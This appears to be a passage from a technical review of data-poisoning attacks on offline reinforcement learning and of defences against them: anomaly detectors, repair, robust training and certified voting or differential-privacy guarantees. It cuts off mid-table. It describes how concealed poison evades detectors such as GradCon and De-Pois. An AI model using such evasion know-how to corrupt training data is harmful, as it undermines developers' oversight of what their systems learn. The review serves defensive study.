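| Hopper | clean | 8.0% | 24.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
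| Hopper | poison | 7.6% | 24.5% | 12.8% | 11.6% |
| HalfCheetah | clean | 7.9% | 24.1% | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| HalfCheetah | poison | 9.0% | 25.1% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Walker2D | clean | 6.9% | 25.8% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Walker2D | poison | 6.9% | 24.8% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Average | clean | 7.6% | 24.7% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Average | poison | 7.8% | 24.8% | 12.5% | 11.9% |

GradCon flagged about 16% of the data, calculated as the poisoning rate times recall divided by precision (0.05 × 0.248 / 0.078). In a file of a million transitions, it would flag 12,400 of the 50,000 altered transitions and about 146,600 of the 950,000 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 15.4%.

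Random flagging would have a precision of 5%, and GradCon's was 1.6 times that. This is not much help in practice, because deleting everything it flagged would lower the poisoning rate only from 5% to 4.5% and would also remove 15% of the clean data. Flagging the whole file would give an F1 of 9.5%, not far below the reported 12.5%.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 1.6%, or one altered transition in every 63 flags. Zhou and colleagues report no detection results at 1% to check this calculation against, even though their main claim about damage is for that rate. The real recall could be different, because at 1% the attack would alter only the rarest patterns, which may have unusually high anomaly scores.

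### What the "clean" columns could mean

The paper does not explain the "clean" columns. Precision and recall require a set of transitions that the detector should find, and clean data has no poisoned transitions.

These columns cannot measure how well GradCon recognises clean transitions. With 5% of the data altered, a recall of 24.7% would mean that GradCon correctly recognised 23.5% of the file as clean. If those were only 7.6% of everything it called clean, it would have called about three times as many transitions clean as the file contains.

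Zhou and colleagues most likely scored the same transitions before and after altering them. If so, GradCon flagged 24.7% of them before the change and 24.8% after. Its slight advantage over chance would then come almost entirely from the attacker's choice of rare transitions, which look a little unusual even when unaltered.

This reading fits the individual tasks too. After the attack, precision fell on Hopper, rose on HalfCheetah and stayed the same on Walker2D, as one would expect if the differences were noise. But the columns might compare an autoencoder trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data. In that case, a clean reference set would have made no difference, and the results could not separate the effect of the poison from the effect of rarity.

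Five of the six printed F1 values for the individual tasks differ from the values implied by the precision and recall beside them, by up to 1.6 percentage points, which is too much for rounding to explain. Averaging over repeated runs can explain a printed F1 that is too low, because an average of F1 scores is never higher than the F1 of the average precision and recall. But three of the five are too high, so at least those are probably misprints or come from different runs. The corrected averages, 11.6% and 11.9%, do not change the conclusion.

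The description has other, more important gaps. Kwon and colleagues built GradCon from convolutional layers, which suit images. Zhou and colleagues do not say how they adapted it to lists of joint angles and velocities, whether they trained it on clean data, or how they chose a threshold that flags 16% of a file in which 5% is poisoned. A stricter threshold might have given much higher precision, or precision no better than chance. The text mentions only Walker2D, while the table covers three tasks. A poorly adapted detector could produce the same numbers as a well-hidden attack, and Zhou and colleagues report no result on an easier attack to show that their version of GradCon worked.

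### The comparison with images

Zhou and colleagues contrast the F1 of 12.5% with GradCon's "over 87%" on other datasets. They seem to be referring to a test in which Kwon and colleagues trained the autoencoder on pictures of one kind of clothing and then mixed in pictures of other kinds. F1 fell steadily from 96.7% when 10% of the test images were outliers to 87.1% when 50% were.

This task was much easier because a shoe among shirts differs from them in most of its pixels, while CSDPC changes each number only slightly. The autoencoder was also trained only on normal images, a set-up that Kwon and colleagues took from *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* (Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues, 2018).

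The two F1 scores may measure different things. If a detector's ability stays the same, its F1 for finding outliers should rise as outliers become more common, because precision rises. Kwon and colleagues' F1 fell while their AUC stayed between 0.933 and 0.938, which suggests that their F1 measures how well the detector recognises normal images. On that measure, calling every image normal gives 0.947 when 10% are outliers.

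On the poisoned robot data, the same measure gives GradCon an F1 of 90%, higher than the 87% that was supposed to show how well it normally works. Of the 841,000 transitions that GradCon left unflagged, about 803,400 were clean, which gives a precision of 95.5% for clean data. Its recall was 84.6%. GradCon still did badly on CSDPC, but the comparison with 87% doesn't show that.

### Scoring whole sequences

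GradCon scores each transition separately, but CSDPC alters several consecutive steps. A detector could combine weak evidence from these steps by averaging the scores over each run of five. If the scores are normally distributed and the noise in neighbouring steps is independent, averaging would raise recall from 25% to about 40% and precision from 8% to 12% at the same false-positive rate.

Neighbouring steps of a walking robot are very similar, so the real gain from averaging would be smaller. If GradCon responds only to rarity, averaging would flag rare sequences in a clean file just as readily, so the flags would not show that anyone had tampered with the file. As a defence, Zhou and colleagues suggest checking whether sequences are plausible, but they do not test this.

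### Deleting the rare sequences also hurts

Even a perfect detector would not fully solve the problem. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues deleted the sequences with rare patterns instead of altering them. This also made the trained policy worse, although the full CSDPC attack did more damage. They attribute the difference to the attack also changing how often the common patterns occur.

A developer who found and deleted every altered transition would end up with the same dataset as in this experiment. A policy trained on it would do better than one trained on the poisoned file, but the dataset would still lack examples of the rare situations. To recover fully, the developer would need to repair the altered transitions or record new ones.

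The experiment also suggests that filtering clean data can be harmful. If the "clean" columns have their most likely meaning, GradCon would flag about a quarter of these rare transitions in an unpoisoned dataset. A developer who deleted the flagged transitions as a precaution would cause some of the damage an attacker intends.

### Poisoned estimates of a policy's value

Lobo and colleagues, who first presented their work in 2022, study an attack on a different step, off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. A hospital might use it to decide whether a new treatment policy is good enough to try on patients. If an attacker distorts the estimate, the hospital may adopt a harmful policy or reject a good one, even if nobody has tampered with the policy itself.

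Many of these methods use importance sampling, which weights each recorded trajectory by the probability that the new policy would take the same actions divided by the probability that the old policy would. The weight is a product over steps, like the ratio in the coverage argument, so small errors multiply. If the estimated probability of the old policy's action is 10% too low at each of ten steps, the weight is almost three times too large.

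Lobo and colleagues tested whether attacks on two methods could be detected. Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) relies only on importance weights. The weighted doubly robust method (WDR) combines these weights with a learned value function, which gives an attacker two ways to distort the estimate.

The three datasets come from simulators. In Cancer, four numbers describe a tumour, and the policy decides whether to give chemotherapy. In HIV, six numbers describe a patient, and there are four possible treatments. In Gridworld, the state is a position with two coordinates. The datasets have at most 15,000, 50,000 and 25,000 transitions respectively, far fewer than the million in most of the robot datasets.

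The attacker alters the states in 5% of the transitions by up to half a standard deviation. Lobo and colleagues calculate this standard deviation from the distances between pairs of states, not from the spread of each feature, which makes it larger. If a state has k uncorrelated features, each with standard deviation s, the typical distance between two states is s · √(2k). An attack that changes only one feature can therefore move it by up to 1.0s in Gridworld, 1.4s in Cancer and 1.7s in HIV. Most of their experiments add up absolute changes instead of using Euclidean distance, which makes the limit larger still.

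### Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor

The table gives the detection rates that Lobo and colleagues report. The precision columns follow from those rates at a poisoning rate of 5% and are not in their paper.

| Method attacked | Data | Isolation Forest: recall | False positives | Precision | Local Outlier Factor: recall | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | Cancer | 100% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
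| WDR | HIV | 47% | 16% | 13% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| WDR | Gridworld | 100% | 90% | 6% | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| PDIS | Cancer | 100% | 31% | 15% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| PDIS | HIV | 17% | 17% | 5% | 32% | 7% | 19% |
| PDIS | Gridworld | 100% | 50% | 10% | 3% | 6% | 3% |

Lobo and colleagues conclude that the altered points are "not readily distinguishable" from the originals. This seems too strong for Cancer, where Isolation Forest put nearly all of the altered points in the highest-scoring 30% of the data. Deleting everything it flagged in the WDR test would remove the poison along with about a quarter of the clean data. A developer with plenty of data might accept that loss, especially if the alternative is a wrong decision about chemotherapy.

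A stricter threshold might have worked even better. Isolation Forest flagged between 17% and 91% of the data in these tests, so Lobo and colleagues evidently did not match the threshold to the poisoning rate. They report results at only one threshold per test and give no AUC. The 100% recall on Gridworld in the WDR test is much less impressive, because a detector that flags 90% of clean points will catch most altered ones even if its scores are unrelated to poisoning.

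If the poisoning rate were 1% and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, Isolation Forest's precision for the WDR attack on Cancer would drop from 17% to about 4%. It would still remove nearly all the poisoned samples, so low precision would matter less than it does for GradCon, which misses three quarters of them.

Local Outlier Factor did worse than random flagging in four of the six tests, flagging altered points less often than clean ones. A likely reason is that the attack moved many similar states in the same direction, forming a tight group of altered points far from the clean data. Isolation Forest can find such a group, but Local Outlier Factor tends to miss it. Lobo and colleagues do not examine where the altered points lie, so this explanation is a guess.

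For HIV, the better detector depended on which estimate the attacker targeted, even though the original data came from the same simulated patients both times. Isolation Forest found 47% of the altered points when the attack was on WDR but did no better than chance when it was on PDIS. Local Outlier Factor found 32% in the PDIS attack but only 8% in the WDR attack. A developer who doesn't know which estimate the attacker wants to distort therefore has no good way to choose between the two detectors.

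The two HIV attacks also did very different amounts of harm. In a separate experiment with the same poisoning rate and size of change, Lobo and colleagues found an error of 118% in the WDR estimate but only 1.6% in the PDIS estimate. Isolation Forest therefore detected about half of the poison in the more harmful attack and missed the less harmful one. This fits the argument that harmful poison leaves a larger trace, but Local Outlier Factor shows the reverse pattern, and two attacks on one dataset are too few to settle the question.

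### How far the results carry over

Isolation Forest would probably do worse on robot data. A HalfCheetah transition contains 41 numbers, and the method is more likely to miss a change to one of them than a change to one of the two to six numbers in these states. CSDPC's changes are probably smaller as well, although its cap does not convert directly into standard deviations.

Both tests also omit the environment's transition and reward rules, which may be the most useful information. In Gridworld, one action always moves the agent by 0.2 in one direction and 0.45 in the other. The second action moves it by 0.3 and 0.5, or occasionally sends it back to the start. The reward is a fixed function of position. An attacker who shifts a recorded state without changing its neighbours or reward breaks these rules, and a few lines of code could find the mismatch. Local Outlier Factor caught at most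 3% of the same altered points.

The rules governing tumours and walking robots are not this simple, so a developer would have to learn them from data. CSDPC's changes might then be smaller than the learned model's errors, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Lobo and colleagues tested a detector that predicts the next state.

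## Detectors that learn what clean data looks like

Kwon and colleagues designed GradCon for images, and Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor ignore the order in which transitions occur. These detectors may have failed because they are poorly suited to robot data. If so, a better detector could still find small changes. The obvious candidates are detectors that learn how one recorded step normally leads to the next. Some learn this from the suspect file itself, and others from data the developer already trusts.

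### Training a diffusion model on a partly corrupted file

ADG, the repair method of Liu and colleagues, has to find corrupted steps before it can repair them. It does this with a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to an example, and the network learns to predict that noise. At noise level k, an example x becomes:

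x_k = √ᾱ_k · x + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ_k is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as k rises. When k is high, little of the original example remains.

A network trained this way on a poisoned file can learn to reproduce the poison too. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by training the detector only on level 30 and above of 100 noise levels, where the added noise hides much of the difference between clean and corrupted examples.

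Suppose the corruption is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a level where ᾱ is 0.9, a clean example contains noise with a variance of 0.1, and a corrupted one contains noise with a variance of 1.0 (0.1 + 0.9), ten times as much. At a level where ᾱ is 0.1, the variances are almost the same, at 0.9 and 1.0. Liu and colleagues prove that for any limited amount of such corruption, some starting level makes the two distributions as similar as desired. A higher starting level also removes more detail from the clean data, so they have to balance the two effects.

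The trained network then scores each step of the file:

1. Take a window of 11 consecutive steps, with the step to be judged in the middle. Each step consists of either the state alone or the state, action and reward.
2. Multiply the window by √ᾱ for level 30, without adding any noise.
3. Use the network to predict the noise in the window.
4. Square the predicted values for the middle step and add them up. The sum is the anomaly score.
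5. Rescale the scores of the whole file to run from 0 to 1, and flag every step above 0.2.

No noise was added, so the prediction should be close to zero for a clean step and close to the noise that the corruption introduced for a corrupted one. The neighbouring steps help because they show roughly where the robot should be. Liu and colleagues found that detection improved as the window grew from a single step to three steps on either side, but longer windows made little further difference.

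### Why small changes are much harder to see

Liu and colleagues also derive how strongly corruption should affect the score. Let ι be the standard deviation of the corrupting noise and σ the standard deviation of the network's own prediction error. A clean step has an average squared prediction of σ² per number, and corruption adds ι²ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ) to that. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

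SNR = ι² · ᾱ / ((1 − ᾱ) · σ²)

The ratio is highest when ᾱ is large, which is why ADG scores steps at the lowest noise level it trained on. The ratio also grows with the square of ι, so halving the perturbation cuts it to a quarter.

The effect on detection is severe. The table assumes a ratio of 4 for noise of one standard deviation, a state of 17 numbers (as in Walker2D), and independent, normally distributed noise and errors. The AUC is calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

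| Noise, in standard deviations | Signal-to-noise ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

A detector could be almost perfect on large noise and almost useless on noise a tenth as large. Better training would reduce σ and improve the detector's results across the whole table, but the dependence on the square would remain. The formula also assumes that the prediction error is the same for clean and corrupted steps, which may not hold because the network trains only on windows with a lot of added noise but scores windows with no added noise.

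### What ADG detected

Liu and colleagues show ADG's detection results as plots and give no precision, recall or AUC. In box plots for nine datasets, corrupted steps have clearly higher scores than clean ones. They also tracked the share of corrupted steps that the detector missed on two small datasets, one of a robot working in a kitchen (3,680 transitions) and one of a robot hand moving an object (10,000). A detector trained with ordinary diffusion found some of the corruption at first but soon overfitted to it. The detector trained from level 30 upwards missed the fewest corrupted steps, and they conclude that nearly all the steps it accepted as clean were unaltered.

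The threshold of 0.2 is harder to justify outside an experiment. Liu and colleagues found that on Walker2D it gave the repaired dataset closest to the original, but a developer with a poisoned dataset has no original to compare it with. The rescaling also depends on the most extreme scores in the dataset, so the same threshold could flag very different shares of two datasets.

These tests used heavy corruption. Liu and colleagues altered 30% of the states. Each state normally appears in two transitions, as the next state in one and the current state in the other, so about 51% of transitions (1 − 0.7²) contained a false state. The lowest rate they tried was 10% of states, or about 19% of transitions, and at that rate they report only how well the trained policies performed.

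The changes were also large. Each number in a corrupted state moved by a random amount of up to one standard deviation, with a typical change of 0.58. In the tests that also corrupted actions and rewards, the false rewards were spread evenly between −30 and 30. A Hopper agent that earns 3,500 over a 1,000-step episode averages 3.5 per step, so a simple range check would catch most of the false rewards.

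Liu and colleagues also tested gradient-based corruption, which chooses changes that lower a trained Q-network's estimate, within the same limit of one standard deviation. They do not report separate detection results for it, but the trained policies' scores give some indirect evidence. After ADG had repaired the data, IQL's average normalised score was 37.4 with random changes to the states and 37.9 with gradient-based ones. For a more robust version of IQL, the scores were 40.2 and 39.4. If ADG had missed most of the gradient-based changes, larger differences would be likely. However, these changes also did less damage without repair, so missing some of them would have lowered the scores less.

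ADG and GradCon faced very different tasks, so their results don't show that ADG succeeds where GradCon failed. GradCon had to find the small changes made by Zhou and colleagues, which are capped at 0.2 when the largest entry of a state is 4. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, a change of 0.2 is about a third of ADG's typical noise and would give about an eighth of the signal.

For a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, though, the same change would be two standard deviations, twice the largest change in ADG's main tests, and a detector that measures every feature in standard deviations might find it easily. The direction of the changes matters too. Independent noise at each step makes a trajectory jagged, whereas Zhou and colleagues' attack shifts runs of consecutive steps towards common patterns, which may leave the trajectory smoother. Nobody appears to have run ADG on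 that attack, or GradCon on ADG's noise, so we can't tell from the published results whether one detector is better or just had an easier task.

### Ensemble scores on driving data

Another approach needs no clean reference set, but its detection figures come from student work. In *Self-Supervised Data Quality Scoring for Offline RL in Driving*, a Stanford course project, Gasiorowski trained ten neural networks on a partly corrupted Carla dataset. Each network gave every transition a suspicion score, and the ensemble flagged a transition if more than half of the networks voted against it.

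Gasiorowski changed state features, swapped in plausible actions from other situations and mismatched parts of transitions. Every value stayed in its valid range, so each number in a corrupted transition could look normal on its own. The table also includes the accuracy a developer would get by flagging nothing.

| Share corrupted | AUC | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
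| 10% | 0.86 | 91% | 90% |
| 30% | 0.76 | 82% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.61 | 68% | 50% |

The AUC falls as corruption becomes more common, probably because the networks learn from the same corrupted file. Detection may therefore work better at low poisoning rates, where most of the file is clean, but Gasiorowski did not test any rate below 10%.

With 10% of transitions corrupted, the ensemble's 91% accuracy is only one percentage point higher than it would get by flagging nothing. More than half of its flags must have been correct, because otherwise accuracy would be no higher than 90%. But if the scores of clean and corrupted transitions follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 91% mean that the ensemble missed more than half of the corrupted transitions. A different threshold would have caught more of them, with more false alarms.

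The project's two results tables also give different results for ten networks at 30% corruption. The first gives an AUC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 82%, and the second gives 0.82 and 87%. The lower figures match the second table's result for five networks, so the first table may have used five networks by mistake. Gasiorowski does not state how large the changes were or exactly what the networks learned to predict, which makes the experiment hard to repeat. It suggests only that the idea deserves a proper test.

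### Detectors that start from trusted data

A detector trained on the suspect data risks learning to treat poisoned samples as normal. De-Pois, a defence from 2021, avoids this by starting from a small set of trusted examples. A generative network produces more examples like them, and a "mimic model" learns from this enlarged set how a cleanly trained model would behave. De-Pois then compares new examples with the mimic model's predictions and rejects those that fit badly. The method does not require knowing the type of attack in advance.

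Hu and colleagues adapted this idea in their June 2026 study of poisoned world models. Their CUSUM detector compared each recorded next state with the prediction of a world model trained on clean data. It did little better than guessing on well-hidden poison. They did not run the original De-Pois, which uses a generative network.

Their setting is offline in the sense that the agent updates its model from a fixed file, but the agent uses the model to plan instead of learning a policy from the file. The detector also had the advantage of a reference model trained on a million clean transitions, which a developer who trains a policy from scratch on downloaded data would rarely have.

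Hu and colleagues also report the average gap between prediction and record, as a fraction of the prediction's size. On most tasks, poisoning hardly changed this average, which stayed at 0.090 for the walking humanoid and rose from 0.080 to 0.081 for the robot arm pushing an object.

However, an average over the whole file can hide large changes in a small share of the transitions. For a simulated running cheetah, the average gap rose only from 0.028 to 0.034. But the attacker had altered just 10% of the transitions, so the gap for those must have grown by about 0.06 on average, roughly twice the average gap in the clean file. A detector that scored individual transitions might have found many of them, but Hu and colleagues do not report that test.

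Hu and colleagues did measure damage at lower poisoning rates. With a concealment weight of 0.9, the return on Humanoid-Walk was 866 for the clean agent, 844 with 1% of transitions altered, 739 with 5% and 521 with 10%. Altering 10% therefore cut the return by 40%, and the detector's AUC at the same weight and rate was 0.520. If both tests used the same attack, poison can do considerable harm while largely escaping this detector. But the returns varied widely between test episodes, and they report no detection results at 1% or 5%.

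Another way to use trusted data is to train a network to distinguish it from the suspect file. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) does this with whole trajectories. The network's output gives an estimate of the density ratio, which is how common a trajectory is in clean data relative to the suspect file. Trajectories with a low ratio get less weight in policy training.

The ratio has a weakness at low poisoning rates. Let p be the density of clean trajectories, q the density of poisoned ones and ρ the share of trajectories that are poisoned. The ratio is then:

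p / ((1 − ρ)p + ρq)

A trajectory that is ten times as common among poisoned data as among clean data has a ratio of 0.18 if half the file is poisoned, 0.53 if 10% is poisoned, and 0.92 if 1% is poisoned. At 1%, the trajectory therefore keeps almost its full weight, even though it is strong evidence of poison. The ratio reliably detects rare poison only if the poison looks almost nothing like clean data.

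### Does the next state follow from the action?

A dynamics check uses information that most of the earlier detectors ignore. The developer trains a model f to predict the next state and scores each transition by how far the actual next state s′ is from the prediction f(s, a). Hu and colleagues' reference-model test is a dynamics check.

How well it works depends on the size of the change compared with the model's ordinary error. Suppose the model's errors in the 11 numbers of a Hopper state are independent and normally distributed, and the attacker shifts every number in the next state by the same multiple of the usual error. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a poisoning rate of 5%, the squared gap would give roughly these results:

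| Shift, as a multiple of the model's usual error | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 19% |
| 1 | 33% | 63% |
| 2 | above 99% | 84% |

Halving the model's error would therefore turn a mediocre detector into an excellent one. Real errors are less uniform, because a model that predicts steady walking well may be far off when a foot hits the ground. Many of the false alarms would then come from falls in clean data. The check also doesn't detect false rewards, so the developer would need a separate model for those.

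Filtering data with an inaccurate dynamics model may be worse than not filtering at all, since large prediction errors could cause a developer to delete clean transitions. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) found a similar effect when using predicted next states for a different purpose, to classify actions that are absent from an offline dataset. In one test, it replaced the dynamics model, trained for 100,000 steps, with versions saved after 10,000 and 20,000 steps. The resulting policies were consistently worse on two HalfCheetah datasets, and on one of them, a poorly trained model could give a worse policy than leaving out the classification.

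The closest recent method for judging recorded data in this way may be that of Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*. Their aim is to give clumsy or confusing robot demonstrations less influence, and they do not study poisoning. Instead of predicting the outcome of an action, their network has to pick the recorded outcome from a pool that also contains outcomes from other samples. The score is:

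T = ln(probability given to the recorded outcome ÷ probability from guessing)

With 100 candidates, a network that is only guessing gives the recorded outcome a probability of 1%, and T is 0. If the network gives it 50%, T is ln(50), or about 3.9. Demonstrations with high scores get up to four times the normal weight in training, and those with negative scores get less than the normal weight, down to a quarter.

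A score like this should catch an outcome that belongs to a completely different action. It would probably miss a small change, because a next state changed by a few per cent is still much closer to the true outcome than to outcomes from other samples. The score also doesn't use rewards. Zhang and colleagues measure how often the trained robots complete their tasks, but not how many bad samples the score identifies.

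### Attackers who know the detector

Random noise and simple gradient attacks are not designed to avoid detection. Hu and colleagues compared a simple gradient attack with their own attack, which is designed to avoid detection, on the pushing task, where the clean agent's return was 1,784. The simple attack lowered the return to 1,666 and raised the average prediction gap from 0.080 to 0.098. Their own attack lowered the return slightly further, to 1,641, with a gap of only 0.081. Good results against simple attacks are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch attacks designed to evade it. The ADG experiments used a simple attack, because their gradient-based corruption lowers the estimated value but is not designed to look normal.

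The original version of De-Pois has a similar problem. According to *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, even simple attacks can defeat it if the attacker knows its structure and can build a copy of the model that evaluates the data.

Keeping the detector's reference model secret might help, but the changes would still be small. The evidence for learned detectors comes mostly from changes that are large or that break the link between consecutive steps. No one has tested whether these detectors can find small, deliberate perturbations in 1% to 5% of an offline dataset, so GradCon's failure there does not yet show that the problem is anomaly scoring itself.

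## Limiting the harm instead of finding the poison

An attacker disguises poison so that a detector will miss it. The disguise is useless if the developer doesn't try to find the poison and instead trains in a way that limits the damage any small group of records can do. This is the main attraction of the third view, and the weak results of anomaly scores at low poisoning rates strengthen the case for it. When 1% of transitions are poisoned, even a good detector flags mostly clean ones, and a developer who deletes them loses real data, often from rare situations.

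### What a perfect filter would be worth

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested how much a perfect detector would help. They took replay datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, corrupted 30% of the states at random, and trained five algorithms on four versions of each dataset: the clean original, the corrupted version, the corrupted version with every corrupted step removed, and a version that ADG had repaired. CQL, IQL and RIQL (a version of IQL built to withstand corruption) learn from individual transitions. Decision Transformer (DT) and its robust variant, RDT, learn from sequences of steps.

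Perfect filtering did not fully restore performance, especially when the dataset was small. The sequence models, DT and RDT, did badly on filtered data because the filter left gaps in the trajectories. Repaired data worked much better for them, and about as well as perfectly filtered data for CQL, IQL and RIQL.

Liu, Yang and colleagues chart this four-way comparison and give exact scores for the corrupted and repaired files. The table averages those normalised scores over the three robots. The small files hold about 10% of the data.

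| Algorithm | Full file, corrupted | Full file, repaired | Small file, corrupted | Small file, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 37.1 | 49.6 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| IQL | 28.1 | 43.0 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| RIQL | 22.7 | 44.5 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| DT | 42.1 | 58.0 | 20.1 | 32.6 |
| RDT | 46.9 | 55.3 | 23.1 | 28.4 |

They describe the repaired results as close to the clean ones. In a separate test on missing data, they report clean scores for the full files that average 60.2, but they don't name the algorithm. If DT, CQL, IQL and RIQL all score about that on clean data, repair brings DT close to its clean score but leaves the other three 11 to 17 points short.

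Much of the harm from filtering comes from the amount of data it removes. With 30% of states corrupted, about 51% of transitions contain a false state, and a perfect filter removes all of them. The small HalfCheetah file had 20,000 transitions from 20 trajectories, so about 9,800 would remain. For a model that reads 20 steps at a time, the chance that a 20-step run has no missing steps is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

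These losses would be much smaller at the poisoning rates considered here. With 5% of states corrupted, a perfect filter removes about 10% of transitions and leaves 36% of 20-step runs intact. With 1% corrupted, it removes 2% and leaves 82% intact. The experiment therefore shows that deleting transitions does some harm, but not that a perfect filter would do much harm at 1% corruption.

Real filters also delete clean steps, and at low poisoning rates these false alarms account for most of the lost data. GradCon flagged about 16% of the robot data when 5% was poisoned. If its flags were independent, only about 3% of 20-step runs would have no flagged steps. Flags probably cluster, so the true share would be higher, but a sequence model would still lose much of its data.

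Liu, Yang and colleagues also tried a realistic filter that deleted every step ADG's own detector flagged. It did not consistently help IQL or RIQL, even with a stricter threshold. They then removed the remaining poisoned steps by hand. Training on the repaired file still gave better policies than training on this hand-cleaned file, which contained no poison but also lacked every clean step the detector had wrongly flagged.

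ADG repairs a file by training a second diffusion network on the steps its detector accepted, then using that network to replace each flagged step with an estimate based on its neighbours. A false alarm does less damage this way than if flagged steps were deleted, because an approximation of the clean step remains. But repair still needs a detector, and it can do harm. On one task with a robot hand and a hammer, RDT's score fell from 116.6 to 93.4 after repair. A network trained mostly on steady walking might also replace a real stumble with an ordinary step.

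Keeping poisoned samples may sometimes be better than deleting them. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, the paper that introduced RDT, reports that even the unmodified Decision Transformer tolerates corrupted data fairly well. But the same model fails when its trajectories have gaps, which deleting samples can create.

### Training that tolerates false records

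Robust algorithms such as RIQL and RDT don't identify which records are false, and their benefit is uneven. In the table, RIQL did worse than ordinary IQL on the corrupted files, although it was designed for corrupted data. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) also finds that both algorithms perform much worse when observations, or several elements at once, are corrupted.

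According to that paper, corrupted data creates sharp minima, which are settings of the network's weights where the training loss is low but rises steeply after a small change. Its remedy is an optimiser that looks for flatter minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. This optimiser improved both IQL and RIQL under random and adversarial corruption. Developers need no clean data or threshold to use it, but it doesn't guarantee protection against future attacks.

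### Weighting trajectories by a clean reference set

*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* takes a middle course. It keeps every trajectory but gives suspicious ones less influence. Its discriminator, which learns to tell the clean reference set from the main file, gives each trajectory a number d between 0 and 1. The weight is:

w = d / (1 − d), limited to the range 0.001 to 2

A trajectory that appears equally likely to come from either set has d = 0.5 and a weight of 1, while one with d = 0.05 has a weight of about 0.05. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, with each trajectory's loss multiplied by its weight.

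The method assumes that the reference set is clean and covers the same behaviour as the good part of the file, and that the discriminator is accurate. Under these assumptions, the paper proves an error bound that does not depend on α, the share of bad trajectories, as long as the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − α). A limit of 2 is enough for up to 50% contamination.

The experiments covered four robots and four kinds of corruption (actions, states, rewards and next states), at contamination levels from 20% to 100%. The table shows how much of its clean performance each method kept. The figures for plain cloning come from the paper's approximation, 1 − 0.8α.

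| Trajectories contaminated | Weighted cloning | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 80% | about 84% |
| 40% | over 80% | about 68% |
| 60% | over 80% | about 52% |
| 80% | over 50% in most cases | about 36% |
| 100% | over 50% in most cases | about 20% |

The results at 100% corruption are puzzling, because no clean trajectories remain for the weights to favour and the paper uses the reference set only to calculate weights. With noise in every trajectory's actions, weighted cloning still earned more than 10,000 on HalfCheetah, while plain cloning earned about 2,500. The theory does not cover this case, and the paper does not explain the result.

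The advantage also shrinks as contamination falls. At 20%, the two methods are hard to tell apart in the table. If the approximation holds at lower levels, plain cloning would keep 96% of its performance at 5% contamination and 99% at 1%, leaving very little for weighting to recover. In some low-contamination tests, weighted cloning did 3% to 7% worse than the best alternative. A targeted attack that does heavy damage at 1% would leave more room for improvement, but the paper includes no test of one.

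Weighting can also discard good data. Cloning ignores rewards, so a trajectory with inverted rewards is still a good example of how to act. But weighted cloning kept only 80% to 90% of its performance on HalfCheetah and Ant under reward poisoning, probably because the discriminator gave those trajectories lower scores.

The reference set held 20% of the expert trajectories. A developer with that much trusted expert data could train on it alone and ignore the suspect file, but the paper does not compare its method with this option.

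### Guarantees from voting

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that holds for every attack up to a stated size, including unknown ones. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical certificate for offline reinforcement learning under general poisoning.

COPA splits the dataset into groups, 50 in the main experiments. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a group based on that trajectory alone. A separate policy trains on each group, and the policies vote on every action. Adding or removing one trajectory can change only one policy, and therefore only one vote.

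Suppose 34 policies vote for "up", 12 for "stay" and 4 for "down". Ten changes could at worst move ten votes from "up" to "stay", and "up" would still win by 24 to 22. Wu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as two changes, one removal and one addition, so "up" would win after any five replacements.

They also certify a minimum total reward by searching through every sequence of events an attacker could cause. This works only if the environment has no randomness and the agent chooses from a short list of actions, which excludes the robot tasks. The search also grows exponentially with the game's length. It could cover only the first 400 of 2,000 steps in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, and the first 75 of 600 in Breakout.

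### Guarantees from noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues removed these restrictions with differential privacy, a technique designed to stop a trained model from revealing any one person's data. The training algorithm caps how far each transition or trajectory can move the network's weights, then adds random noise to the update. This limits the influence of any single record, so the trained policy cannot depend much on a few false ones.

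Let J be the average return of policies trained on clean data, J′ the average for policies trained on poisoned data, and b the largest possible return. One form of the guarantee is:

J′ ≥ e^(−ε) · (J − bδ)

Here ε measures how much the poison can shift the outcome of training, and δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. If J is 80, b is 100, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, then J′ is at least 48.5. Altering more records increases ε and weakens the guarantee. Liu, Cullen and colleagues got better results from a related measure, Rényi differential privacy.

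The noise also makes the policy worse when nobody has attacked. The table gives results for DQN, a standard value-based algorithm. The last two columns show how many records can be altered without changing the chosen action, averaged over the steps of the game.

| Game | Method | Return on clean data | Altered transitions | Altered trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | none | none |
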